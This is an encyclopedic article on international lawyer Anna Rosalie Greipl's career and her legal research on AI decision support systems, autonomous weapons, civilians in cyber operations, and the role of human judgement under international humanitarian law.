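# Anna Rosalie Greipl: career and legal research on artificial intelligence in armed conflict

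## Her career, and the law and systems she studies

Anna Rosalie Greipl is a Geneva-based international lawyer who specializes in international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. She studies what happens when soldiers decide on the use of force with the help of artificial intelligence. Before her doctorate, she was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organization with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war. Most of her work since then has been academic.

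### Education and posts

Greipl earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at the University of Geneva and, in 2016, a master of laws (LLM) in law and politics of international security at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. From 2016 to 2017 she was an intern in Cameroon with GIZ, the German development agency. The project was a reform of the teaching manuals for the country's judicial police and migration officers, according to her University of Geneva staff page, *Anna Rosalie Greipl*. In 2018 she earned a second LLM, in international humanitarian law and human rights, at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a teaching and research institute.

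Her thesis at the Academy won the 2018 Henry Dunant Research Prize. The Geneva Academy's *Three Students Rewarded for their Exceptional Academic Work* (2018) explains that the Prix Henry Dunant foundation gives this student prize in partnership with the Academy at the yearly graduation ceremony. The thesis dealt with a 2017 memorandum between Italy and Libya that left it to Libya to stop refugees and migrants from setting out for Europe. The Prix Henry Dunant's *2018* award notice summarises the legal problem she took up. Human rights treaties bind a state only where it has "effective control" over a territory or a person, and under the memorandum Italian officials had no contact with the people Libya held back. She therefore turned to Article 16 of the draft articles on state responsibility, which makes a state answerable for aiding another state's breach of international law. She concluded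 that, on this ground, Italy may still bear indirect responsibility for abuses in Libya. That responsibility is uncertain because Article 16 requires that the helping state know the circumstances of the breach, and lawyers disagree about whether it must also intend to assist it.

At the ICRC she was a legal associate in the legal division (2018–2019) and then thematic legal adviser on urban warfare (2019–2020). Older biographies, including a March 2025 version of her Geneva Academy biography, date both posts a year earlier. But the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, where she co-headed the diplomacy programme from 2019 to 2021, also gives 2018 as the year she started at the ICRC.

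She began her doctorate in September 2019 at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies, usually called the Geneva Graduate Institute. She was a teaching assistant there until 2023, and from 2021 to 2025 she taught research methods to master's students in international law. Meanwhile, she joined the Geneva Academy as a research assistant, later became a researcher, and worked on its joint project with the ICRC on the digitalization of armed conflict.

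On 26 June 2025 she defended her thesis, which is about the idea of the human decision-maker that IHL takes for granted. Andrea Bianchi supervised it, and Andrew Clapham and Nils Melzer questioned her at the defence. She received the degree summa cum laude. In the Geneva Graduate Institute's interview *Beyond the Binary* (2025), she said she took on the project partly because, after working as a legal adviser, she wanted to "challenge and refine" her own understanding of IHL. The thesis is under embargo until July 2028.

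Her current post is slightly uncertain. In March 2026 the University of Geneva listed her as a postdoctoral researcher in its law faculty and her work at the Geneva Academy as a previous job, but in May 2026 the Academy still listed her as a researcher. The university's entry is probably more current, since it includes publications up to November 2025, while the Academy's list stops at August 2024. She may also have held both posts for a time.

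She has contributed to projects on biometric systems, cyber operations and AI decision support commissioned by military and academic bodies, including the Netherlands Defence Academy, the Lieber Institute at West Point (the US military academy), the University of Exeter and NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. She also teaches on professional courses, such as a yearly seminar for diplomats run by the ICRC and the Academy, and an advanced IHL course of the Cassin Foundation.

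### The 2022 paper on predicting terrorism

The earliest work on AI in her list of publications, *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), is about police and intelligence services. She wrote it with Bianchi for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank. It begins with how the law has changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. States used to mainly react to terrorist crimes, but now they increasingly act before any crime has taken place. In 2006 the Netherlands lowered the threshold for special investigative powers in terrorism cases from "reasonable suspicion" to "indications". In 2017 France made house searches and assigned residence ordinary tools of counter-terrorism. Such measures depend on identifying dangerous people in advance, and states have looked to AI for that. The US National Security Agency's Skynet programme reportedly gathered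 the phone-network data of 55 million people in Pakistan and used a machine learning algorithm to rate each person's risk of being a terrorist.

Bianchi and Greipl object first on legal grounds. An authority that restricts someone's freedom has to justify the measure as necessary. A data-driven learning system derives its own rules from training data instead of following rules written by people. If such a system determines what a threat looks like, the software provides part of the justification. States have no agreed definition of terrorism, so the category can widen without anyone noticing. Suspicion also comes to depend on how closely a person fits a pattern rather than on what the person has done. Someone who wants to contest the measure needs to know its factual grounds, which may be impossible to extract from a model whose workings even its designers cannot follow.

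They also doubt that the predictions are reliable. Learning systems need many examples. Police forces use crime prediction mostly for burglaries, which are plentiful and resemble one another, whereas terrorist attacks are few and each tends to be unique. Because terrorists are also rare, even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,500 of 55 million people are terrorists and that a system classifies 99% of terrorists and 99% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 5,445 terrorists and about 550,000 innocent people, which is roughly a hundred false alarms for every true one.

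The paper is weaker where it compares machines with people. Bianchi and Greipl write that humans are likely to be "far more effective and accurate" than any present AI system at such predictions, but they cite no test comparing analysts with models, and the paper dates from November 2022. Their claim that the human role shrinks to choosing the data and the learning method also fits poorly with one of their own examples. In Germany, a risk assessment tool called RADAR-iTE grades suspected Islamist offenders by the danger they pose, and officials then decide whether to tap a phone or detain someone. A human still makes the decision based on a computer's assessment, and Greipl's later work is about the same arrangement in war.

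### The three rules on attacks

A soldier who attacks must follow three main rules: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully. The ICRC notes in its casebook that parallel rules exist in customary law and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. Customary law is unwritten and develops from what states do and accept as binding, so a state that never joined the Protocol must still follow the customary rules.

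Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature. A civilian car that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front meets it only while they are using it. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

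Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker can expect incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". The assessment depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, including indirect effects such as the loss of a town's water supply.

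Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to put the other two rules into practice. Article 57 of the Protocol lists them, beginning with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Most of the specific duties require only what is "feasible", meaning practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones.

### One decision, step by step

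The ICRC gives a hotel that temporarily houses troops as one example of an object that can become a military objective. Suppose a commander is fighting for a town, and software has marked a hotel on the main road as quarters for an enemy company.

The first rule is distinction. A hotel is normally a civilian building, and under the Protocol it counts as one in case of doubt. It is a target only while it is in military use. If the company moved out last night, the hotel is a civilian object again, whatever the map on the screen shows. Article 57(2)(a)(i) therefore requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, for instance by sending a drone to look again.

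Suppose the soldiers are there, along with a dozen hotel staff, and families live next door. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) then governs the choice of weapon and method. Using a smaller bomb, or attacking when most of the staff have gone home, may reduce the expected harm. If the remaining harm would still be excessive compared with the advantage of striking the company, the proportionality rule forbids the attack, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires the commander not to launch it. A computer can help estimate the number of deaths, but the estimate does not settle whether that number would be excessive. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of 2025 reports that commanders in some states already use computerized estimates of civilian casualties as one source of information.

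Article 57(3) also requires commanders to compare targets. If a fuel depot outside the town would give a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians, the commander must choose the depot. Article 57(2)(c) requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A commander who depends on surprise will claim this exception. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker's duties continue after the order is given. If a bus full of evacuees stops outside the hotel while the aircraft is on its way, the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the strike once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

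### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in this example is an AI decision support system (AI DSS), which uses AI to give analyses, predictions or recommendations to a human who then decides. These systems combine sources such as satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. The ICRC accepts that careful use of them can protect civilians, for example by collecting online information about where civilians are, but it is concerned about how people use the output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, is strongest under stress. A commander who orders the strike solely because the hotel is marked on the screen is, in the ICRC's phrase, a "human rubber stamp". The patterns a model learned may also be outdated once fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise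 the other.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes when they match. An AWS need not contain AI. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and the air-defence systems that meet the definition generally run on simple rule-based software.

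In the hotel example, a commander using an AI DSS judges whether it is lawful to strike that building on that night with those people inside. The user of an AWS does not choose the particular target or the moment of the strike, so the whole legal assessment has to happen before activation. In the ICRC's view, the user must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. "Houses soldiers" is also a poor target profile, since a hotel housing soldiers looks much like one housing tourists. The ICRC gives the similar example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, which may also hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable AWS and those that target people, and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.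 For AI DSS, it has so far issued 16 preliminary recommendations, covering areas such as testing, data quality and user training. States do not all agree with the ICRC on what existing law already requires of AWS.

A decision support system differs from an AWS in that a human makes the decision. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), this distinction holds even when the system feeds its output straight to a weapon. The definition is clear, but an officer who spends an hour checking the hotel against other sources and one who approves it in ten seconds both count as human decision-makers, even though only the first has done much of what Article 57 demands.

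Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 57 requires a human to make the assessment. The ICRC points out that the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that task to a machine. Some specialists in the law of war argue that the article requires an analysis but does not reserve it for human judgement, and that weapons with autonomous functions may one day do it as well as people, or better.

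## The reports she worked on with the Red Cross

In November 2022 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy held two online workshops for experts on how AI decision support systems affect decisions to use force. The workshops were part of a joint project, started in September 2020, on the digitalization of armed conflict. The project also covers the harm cyber operations do to societies and the growing number of civilians who take part in such operations. Greipl worked on two of its reports, one on AI (2024) and one on civilians (2025).

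The AI report, *Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*, is dated March 2024. Greipl drafted it, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, according to the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). The report brings together themes from the workshops and does not necessarily state the views of the experts or of the two institutions, so not every claim in it is Greipl's own position. But she made many of the same points in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, a post she and Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog in August 2024.

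The workshops also predate the chat-style models that the US military now reportedly uses in targeting. The experts met before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### What the systems do

The report distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive tasks. When a drone films a column of vehicles, software might label one of them as a tank (descriptive), estimate where the column will be by morning (predictive), or recommend hitting the column at a certain bridge with a certain bomb (prescriptive). One system may do all three. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use the same division and cite the report for it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

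Militaries can use such software at every level of command. At the strategic level, it can forecast conflicts and run wargames, though Blanchard and Bruun think direct help in setting a campaign's aims is still more aspiration than reality. At the operational level, planners can use it to move supplies, draw up target lists and rank the targets. At the tactical level, it can suggest a munition or track a target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when someone they have already chosen as a target arrives at a given place.

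The levels are connected, and Zhou and Greipl warn that a single error can grow as it passes from system to system. If one system wrongly puts a building on a target list, another may then recommend a bomb for it and a third may schedule the aircraft.

### How errors arise and why people miss them

AI performs well on tasks with a goal that can be stated mathematically, such as deciding where to position forces, but the judgements that IHL requires depend on context. The report gives the example of a system that is 95 per cent confident that a person is "in military uniform". Even 100 per cent confidence would not establish that the person is a lawful target, because someone in uniform may be a medic or may be surrendering, and the law protects both.

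The data is another source of error. Wars are uncertain and differ from one another, so data from one may not fit the next. Enemy troops hide vehicles or disguise them as civilian ones, and an opponent who gains access to the training data can corrupt it. The data may also be biased. If the people who labelled the training images tended to mark young men as fighters, the model will do so too. Zhou and Greipl say such systems may treat people differently by age, gender, ethnicity or disability. They also doubt that militaries are investing enough to build and maintain the necessary datasets.

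A person checking the output could in principle catch these errors, but they would need some idea of why the system gave its answer, and with machine learning this is often impossible to work out. Automation bias makes the problem worse. Officers have a strong incentive to accept the system's answer when they cannot see the reasons for it, have little time and know the system is usually right. According to the report, this is a lasting problem in how people work with machines, and better software is unlikely to remove it.

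*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a real attack. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. Press reports indicate that AI systems played a role in the operation and that the US target database was out of date. Analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned the faulty intelligence into action faster than people could check it, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence. In the early phase of recent operations, US forces reportedly engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or roughly one every 70 seconds, although many people would have been working on them in parallel.

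The case supports the concern about speed better than the one about automation bias. By July 2026 the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement on the strike, and no public evidence shows that an officer had reason to doubt an AI output and deferred to it anyway. A neglected database could have led to the same strike without any AI, but AI may change how many old errors an armed force acts on before anyone notices them.

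The report also discusses systems that keep learning while in use. If a model changes with each new batch of data after deployment, the results of earlier tests describe an older version. Zhou and Greipl therefore suggest that militaries may have to restrict such systems.

### Targeting people on a prediction

The report's most distinctive legal argument is about predicting who is dangerous. Under IHL, an attacker may target a person only because of that person's own conduct or status as a fighter, whereas a predictive system relies on comparisons with other people. As Blanchard and Bruun describe it, software may mark someone as a potential target because their daily habits resemble those of people the military already suspects.

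Such a match is weak evidence of what the person has done. A taxi driver may visit the same houses at the same hours as a courier for an armed group. The people in the comparison group may themselves be only suspects, in which case the model has learned to identify people who resemble suspects. A prediction based on last month's movements also does not establish whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting now, which is what counts. Zhou and Greipl conclude that, depending on the training data, it may be questionable whether such predictions can lawfully be used at all in decisions on force.

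A defender of these systems could reply that human analysts also infer a person's role from patterns, and that the law requires feasible verification, not certainty. This is a fair objection to a complete ban. A prediction may be a good reason to watch someone more closely, but it is a much weaker reason to attack them, as a hypothetical example, not taken from the report, can show.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 20 are fighters. A system that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 18 fighters and 49 civilians. Only 27 per cent of the 67 people flagged are fighters. Yet the system has classified 949 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. The same difficulty arose in Greipl's 2022 paper on terrorism, as it does whenever the people sought are rare.

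If an analyst checks all 67 against a separate source that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, about 16 fighters and two or three civilians will remain on the list, so 87 per cent of those left will be fighters. Verification therefore helps a great deal, provided that it is independent. If the analyst simply trusts the system, all 67 stay on the list and still only 27 per cent of them are fighters, which is why automation bias matters so much for the duty to verify targets.

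### The proposed limits

The report suggests that militaries should use AI DSS only in contexts where they have tested them, restrict the systems to certain tasks, and slow decisions down where people need time to think. The invented example also shows why context matters. In a trench where 900 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same system with the same error rates would flag 810 fighters and five civilians, so a test result from the trench would be badly misleading in the district.

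Slower decisions are harder to reconcile with militaries' reasons for buying AI DSS, which they want largely to speed up decisions. Zhou and Greipl ask that users have adequate time and a second source of data to check the output against, but they do not say how much time is adequate or settle which tasks are acceptable. The Academy acknowledges in its announcement that finding the precise measures will take more research.

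The post with Zhou adds two more specific demands, one of which concerns legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Zhou and Greipl want these reviews to cover any AI DSS that is built into a weapon or shapes how soldiers are expected to use one. They also say states should consider reviewing every AI DSS that contributes to decisions on force, at least as policy or good practice. This goes beyond what states are clearly required to do now. Blanchard and Bruun note that it remains uncertain how far Article 36 covers such software, especially its components.

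The other demand is that militaries never build these tools into the command and control of nuclear weapons. Zhou and Greipl give this as a clear example of a use to rule out and do not argue for it at length. They also list ways AI could help protect civilians, which is the subject of a separate article by Greipl. But they warn that an AI DSS cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and would only apply it faster and more widely.

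### Decision support and autonomous weapons compared

In the Academy's announcement, Greipl said that AI DSS raise "distinct legal and conceptual issues" from those of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the report, accountability problems are smaller with decision support because a human decides on the attack, but the distinction becomes less clear when people rely too heavily on the system.

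Blanchard and Bruun agree that autonomous weapons and AI DSS cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI DSS causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. They are less confident that the two categories stay distinct in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without the operator. An AI DSS can also effectively become an autonomous weapon if the operator passively approves whatever it recommends. They think both can raise similar accountability problems. Many people design, train and use an AI DSS, and because its outputs enter the targeting process at several stages, it may be hard to reconstruct how a decision was made.

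Dorsey and Bo (2025) go further in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that these systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally, and they reject the idea that the systems are harmless aids. Their case study is Israel's reported use of such systems since 7 October 2023. Defenders of the Israeli practice reply that the systems serve only the intelligence-gathering stage and that people, including legal advisers, check the targets later. The strength of the criticism therefore depends on how thorough those checks are, which outsiders can judge only from press reports and official statements.

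The report's claim about accountability is partly right. After an unlawful strike that an AI decision support system recommended, investigators can look for the officer who approved the target. With an autonomous weapon there may be no such officer, because no one chose the target individually. But finding the officer does not prove fault, which depends largely on what the officer knew or should have known. An officer who had seconds to decide and could not see why the system recommended the target can plausibly claim to have known very little. Woodcock and Dorsey make the related point that AI makes legal responsibility harder to assign but does not remove it.

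### Reception and intergovernmental talks

Other researchers working on the same problems have cited the 2024 report. Blanchard and Bruun cite it for its division of tasks and for the question of how far people may rely on AI when they make legal assessments. Dorsey (2025) cites it in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, when discussing software that estimates civilian casualties. Dorsey worries that commanders will rely on numbers instead of judgement. If a program predicts four civilian deaths and the commander's preset limit is five, the commander may treat the strike as proportionate without asking what it would achieve. Dorsey also cites the post with Zhou for the principle that an AI DSS may inform human judgement but never replace it. These citations show that the report has helped to frame the academic debate, but they do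 not test its claims or show that any armed force has changed its practice because of it.

Governments have paid much more attention to autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts, created in 2016 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, has discussed them since then. Since 2023 states have also debated them in the UN General Assembly and at summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a broad consensus that existing IHL applies to weapons that use AI.

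AI decision support systems (AI DSS) had no intergovernmental forum of their own when Blanchard and Bruun surveyed the talks in June 2025. The expert group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons. States could add AI DSS to that group's talks, which would draw on a decade of experience but leave little time for uses other than firing weapons. They could start a separate process, which would take extra resources and might produce contradictory rules. Or they could deal with AI DSS only as part of military AI in general. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a separate process, but regard all three options as defensible.

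### Civilians in cyber operations

The project's next report covered, among others, people who supply some of the data for these systems. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) examines how the law treats individuals, hacker groups and technology companies that become involved in a war by digital means.

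Greipl's role is less clear here than in the 2024 report. She is the first of five people named as drafters. The others are Samit D'Cunha, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, and Marco Roscini, who held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Academy from 2022 to 2024. The report does not state who wrote which part, and it calls the ICRC and the Academy its "sole authors". This supports calling her a co-drafter, but not the lead author. The same five people wrote the companion post, *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), published on the same day, 4 November 2025.

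IHL does not forbid adult civilians to take part in hostilities. But they lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part, and they lack the immunity of combatants, so an enemy that captures them may prosecute them under its own law for acts that IHL permits. The drafters apply three criteria for direct participation, which the ICRC published in 2009 and which some states and experts dispute in part. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause this harm directly, or be an integral part of a military operation that does. It must also be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict against another.

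Whether a civilian's phone use meets all three criteria depends on the details. Sending an army the exact coordinates of a target for a planned strike may meet them. Someone who films passing soldiers may only want to warn relatives or record a crime, and attackers must presume that this person is a protected civilian. Installing an app for reporting enemy movements is not enough either. The companion post opens with an imagined war in which citizens feed such reports into an AI platform that supports military decisions. A targeting model that treated phone use near the front as a sign of hostility would conflict with the presumption that the drafters defend.

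The two texts differ slightly on hackers. According to the report, a civilian who hacks to disrupt military operations "will likely" be taking a direct part in hostilities, while the post says only "might". Flooding a civilian website with traffic until it fails may not cause enough harm to count as direct participation. The drafters still consider such an operation against civilian services unlawful, and states must suppress it. States disagree about which cyber operations count as "attacks" under IHL. The ICRC wants them to work towards agreement on how the law applies, and is particularly concerned about operations that cause no physical damage, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

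Members of hacker groups usually remain civilians. They can become combatants, for example if a state formally incorporates their group into its armed forces. In a civil war, a group that exists only online is unlikely to be organized enough to count as a party to the conflict. A state is responsible for what a group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers disagree about how much control this takes, but they agree that money and equipment alone are not enough.

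Companies face similar risks. Employees who defend a military network may be taking a direct part in hostilities, whereas those who develop and sell hacking tools, like workers in an arms factory, are still protected by law. A data centre that serves an army may become a military objective. But networks can quickly reroute traffic, so an attacker may struggle to show that destroying the centre would bring the definite advantage the law requires.

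The drafters advise companies to separate military from civilian customers' data and systems where feasible. They acknowledge that this is sometimes technically impossible and often expensive, and they leave open how far the law already requires it. They mainly advise states to keep civilians away from such activities as far as feasible. A state that involves them anyway should take them into its armed forces, or at least tell them about the risks and their legal duties. For instance, an app for reporting enemy movements should warn users when they install it and each time they use it.

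## Her argument about the human decision-maker

The 2024 report is based on the premise that a human should decide on the use of force, and examines how software can help or mislead that person. In her doctoral thesis, *Demystifying the Human in International Humanitarian Law*, Greipl argues that lawyers have the wrong picture of the human decision-maker, and that this is why they have debated human control over military AI for more than a decade without settling the matter. The thesis is still under embargo, so any account of it must rely on its abstract, an August 2025 interview with the Geneva Graduate Institute, and her posts and conference papers.

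### The ideal commander and the better machine

IHL mostly addresses states, but some rules, such as those in Article 57, presuppose a person who decides. According to Greipl, IHL experts imagine this person as someone who reasons objectively, without emotion or personal bias, and stays in control of his tools. They also tend to imagine a man, brave enough for combat but honourable and restrained. She calls this ideal "the Human", capitalised to distinguish it from any actual officer.

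AI developers promise much the same qualities. They say that algorithms can overcome human bias and apply the law neutrally, and that better engineering will fix the remaining faults. Greipl's 2025 post in the *CyCon 2025 Series* of Articles of War, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, cites the US military research agency DARPA, which promised machine-learning systems that could explain their own rationale. Lawyers use the ideal of unemotional calculation to argue for keeping humans in charge. But software calculates better every year, so the same ideal is also an argument for letting software make the decisions instead.

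Greipl thinks this view is wrong about both people and machines. People shape a system long before anyone uses it, when they fund one project over another and when developers decide what the data should represent. The system then shapes how its users act, much as Google Maps does with drivers who follow it without thinking. She wants lawyers to examine the whole relationship between people and the system, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use, instead of looking for control at one fixed moment. She also wants them to give up the ideal of a perfectly rational human using neutral tools.

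This puts her at odds with meaningful human control, a widely used but unsettled standard for how much control people must keep over weapons and the use of force. Greipl thinks the phrase presupposes a human who stands apart from technology and keeps full agency over it. She sees this as a more basic problem than the standard's vagueness, which many lawyers treat as a gap in the law.

The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, that the word can mean human involvement at any stage of a system's life, including its design, or only the ability to intervene in a particular attack. Greipl's objection is much stronger against the narrow meaning. Diplomats were already considering a system's whole life in 2019, when the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus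 that human-machine interaction may take place at various stages of a weapon's life cycle.

### Posthumanism and the narrative method

Critical posthumanism rejects a sharp line between humans and technology and questions the ideal of the purely rational human. The legal scholar Emily Jones, whom *Posthuman Feminism as Approach to International Law* quotes, describes posthuman theory as an effort both to dismantle hierarchies among people, such as those of gender, race and class, and to end human supremacy over the environment and other nonhumans. Greipl argues that the Enlightenment's supposedly universal human was really a rational man, and that a law built around him risks excluding others from what counts as human. She does not use the theory to argue for doing away with humans.

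Using a narrative method, Greipl treats IHL as meaning that its experts constantly construct and dispute, not as a fixed set of rules. She examines the stories they tell, whose voices they include and which interpretations they choose. Some experts describe soldiers' emotions as "angelic" and others as "beastly", but both describe AI as pure reason. Greipl considers this disagreement irrelevant once one asks how people and AI systems influence each other.

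The method can establish how experts talk, but it is less suited to proving that their picture of the human caused the deadlock. A simpler explanation is that a government that wants to develop autonomous weapons without new restrictions has a reason to resist a treaty, regardless of whether its lawyers hold an Enlightenment view of the human. Shany and Shereshevsky recount that Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding treaty on these weapons in 2018, while the United States has maintained that existing law applies fully to them.

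It is also debatable whether the law demands an unemotional person. Investigators often assess an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done, and a reasonable commander can be afraid. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *International Law's Invisible Frames Symposium* (2022) gives Greipl some support. Its author calls the test a controversial invention, a "rational" solution with emotional elements at its core.

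### April 2024: emotions in legal decisions

On 5 April 2024, Greipl raised the question of a "move towards emotions in IHL" in a post for *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a series on the blog Opinio Juris. She had given a paper with almost the same title in The Hague in October 2023. She set out her reasoning in that paper's extended abstract, which is in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023).

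Some IHL experts think that AI would apply the law more neutrally because it has no emotions. Most are uneasy about this and insist on human control, but they defend it on ethical rather than legal grounds. Greipl seeks a legal basis for it. She draws on psychology and cognitive science to argue that emotions are crucial to rational decisions and are the basis of moral reasoning. Since applying IHL takes moral judgement, a decision-maker without emotions would lack something the task requires.

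She therefore argues that militaries should use AI only for "strongly objective" decisions. In her account, decisions under IHL range from these to "strongly subjective" ones, depending on how much moral judgement they involve. When troops occupy a hotel, for instance, calculating the blast radius of a bomb would be near the objective end, and deciding whether the deaths of the staff would be excessive would be near the subjective end. She concludes that lawyers should ask which tasks to delegate before asking how explainable or predictable a system is. She also proposes that they speak of preserving human judgement instead of human control, because "human judgement" covers software used long before anyone fires a weapon.

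Her rule about which decisions commanders should keep is one of the most practical ideas in her work, but faulty outputs can still distort those decisions, and the rule does not establish which outputs are safe to rely on. An estimate of civilian deaths looks objective, but if it is wrong, a conscientious commander may badly misjudge whether the expected harm is excessive. Greipl herself argued in 2025 that outputs can affect legal classifications even when they do not classify anyone.

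Another objection is that anger and cruelty also lead soldiers to break the law, as Shany and Shereshevsky note. Greipl replies that software is not neutral either, since it takes on the biases of its data, developers and users. This is true, but a biased program still does not take revenge. Her better answer, in the same abstract, is that emotions are present in these decisions anyway, so armies should learn to guide them.

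Interest in the subject has grown since. Tuchtfeld (2026), in *Conference Report*, describes a February 2026 meeting at the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg that set out to develop international law and emotions as a new research field. The participants assumed that emotions are built into how international law operates.

### June 2024: the wrong question

People often ask Greipl whether AI might be better than humans at complying with IHL. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Articles of War, 2024), she rejects the question because it pushes people to take a side for or against AI and implies that a system must meet a human standard. It also treats people and machines as rivals, although militaries already use them together.

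She argues that many of the known problems come from the combination of people and software, not from the software alone. How well a system works depends on the task, the surroundings, the length of the deployment and what its users are able to do with it. A better algorithm cannot fix all of these problems. She would instead ask how human decision-makers, in their interaction with AI systems, can best uphold IHL. Besides the limits proposed in the 2024 report, she suggests training soldiers with different AI interfaces so that they learn to question the output.

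A few months later, Greipl's Geneva Academy colleague Erica Harper took up the question of whether humans or machines make better decisions, which Greipl had rejected. Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded*, calls this a key question. But like Greipl, she is cautious about replacing humans, saying that machines may be unable to replicate every dimension of human decision-making and that people may not want them to.

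The June post also warns against describing software in human terms. Engineers may find words such as "learning", "memory" and "autonomy" useful, but lawyers who use them start to write as if a weapon could "comply with" the law. It is the people who build and use a weapon, not the weapon itself, who have legal duties and reason about norms. "Prediction" is misleading because, as the 2024 report discusses, the output about one person rests on data about others. Such words are hard to avoid, however, and Greipl's own 2023 article on criminal responsibility has "learning systems" in its title.

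### August 2025: a change in legal reasoning

The August 2025 post introduces a chapter she is writing for an Oxford University Press book. In Articles of War's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), Kubo Mačák, one of the book's editors, places her chapter in the part on applications of AI. He expected the book to appear in 2026, but in July 2026 the editors still described it as forthcoming.

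Greipl argues in the post that AI may change the law in practice without anyone amending it. Users may overlook that software works with probabilities, while legal reasoning works with norms. They may also miss errors that match their own assumptions, such as when a system mistakes a disabled civilian for a threat. Greipl fears that officers will gradually adopt the software's focus on optimization and speed in their own reasoning without noticing.

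The presumption of civilian status in case of doubt can illustrate this, though the example is not hers. If targeting software displays a confidence score and a unit requires a score of 90 before proceeding, its officers may, after a few hundred decisions, take "no doubt" to mean "90 or more", although the score leaves out much that would make a careful person hesitate. Dorsey raises a similar concern about the effect of preset limits on civilian deaths on proportionality.

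Greipl documents no case of such a shift, and one would be hard to find by asking officers because, by her account, they would be unaware of it. Researchers could instead give officers the same cases with and without a score and compare their legal reasons. *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, also examines how machine learning systems shape the legal assessments that military practitioners make when choosing targets.

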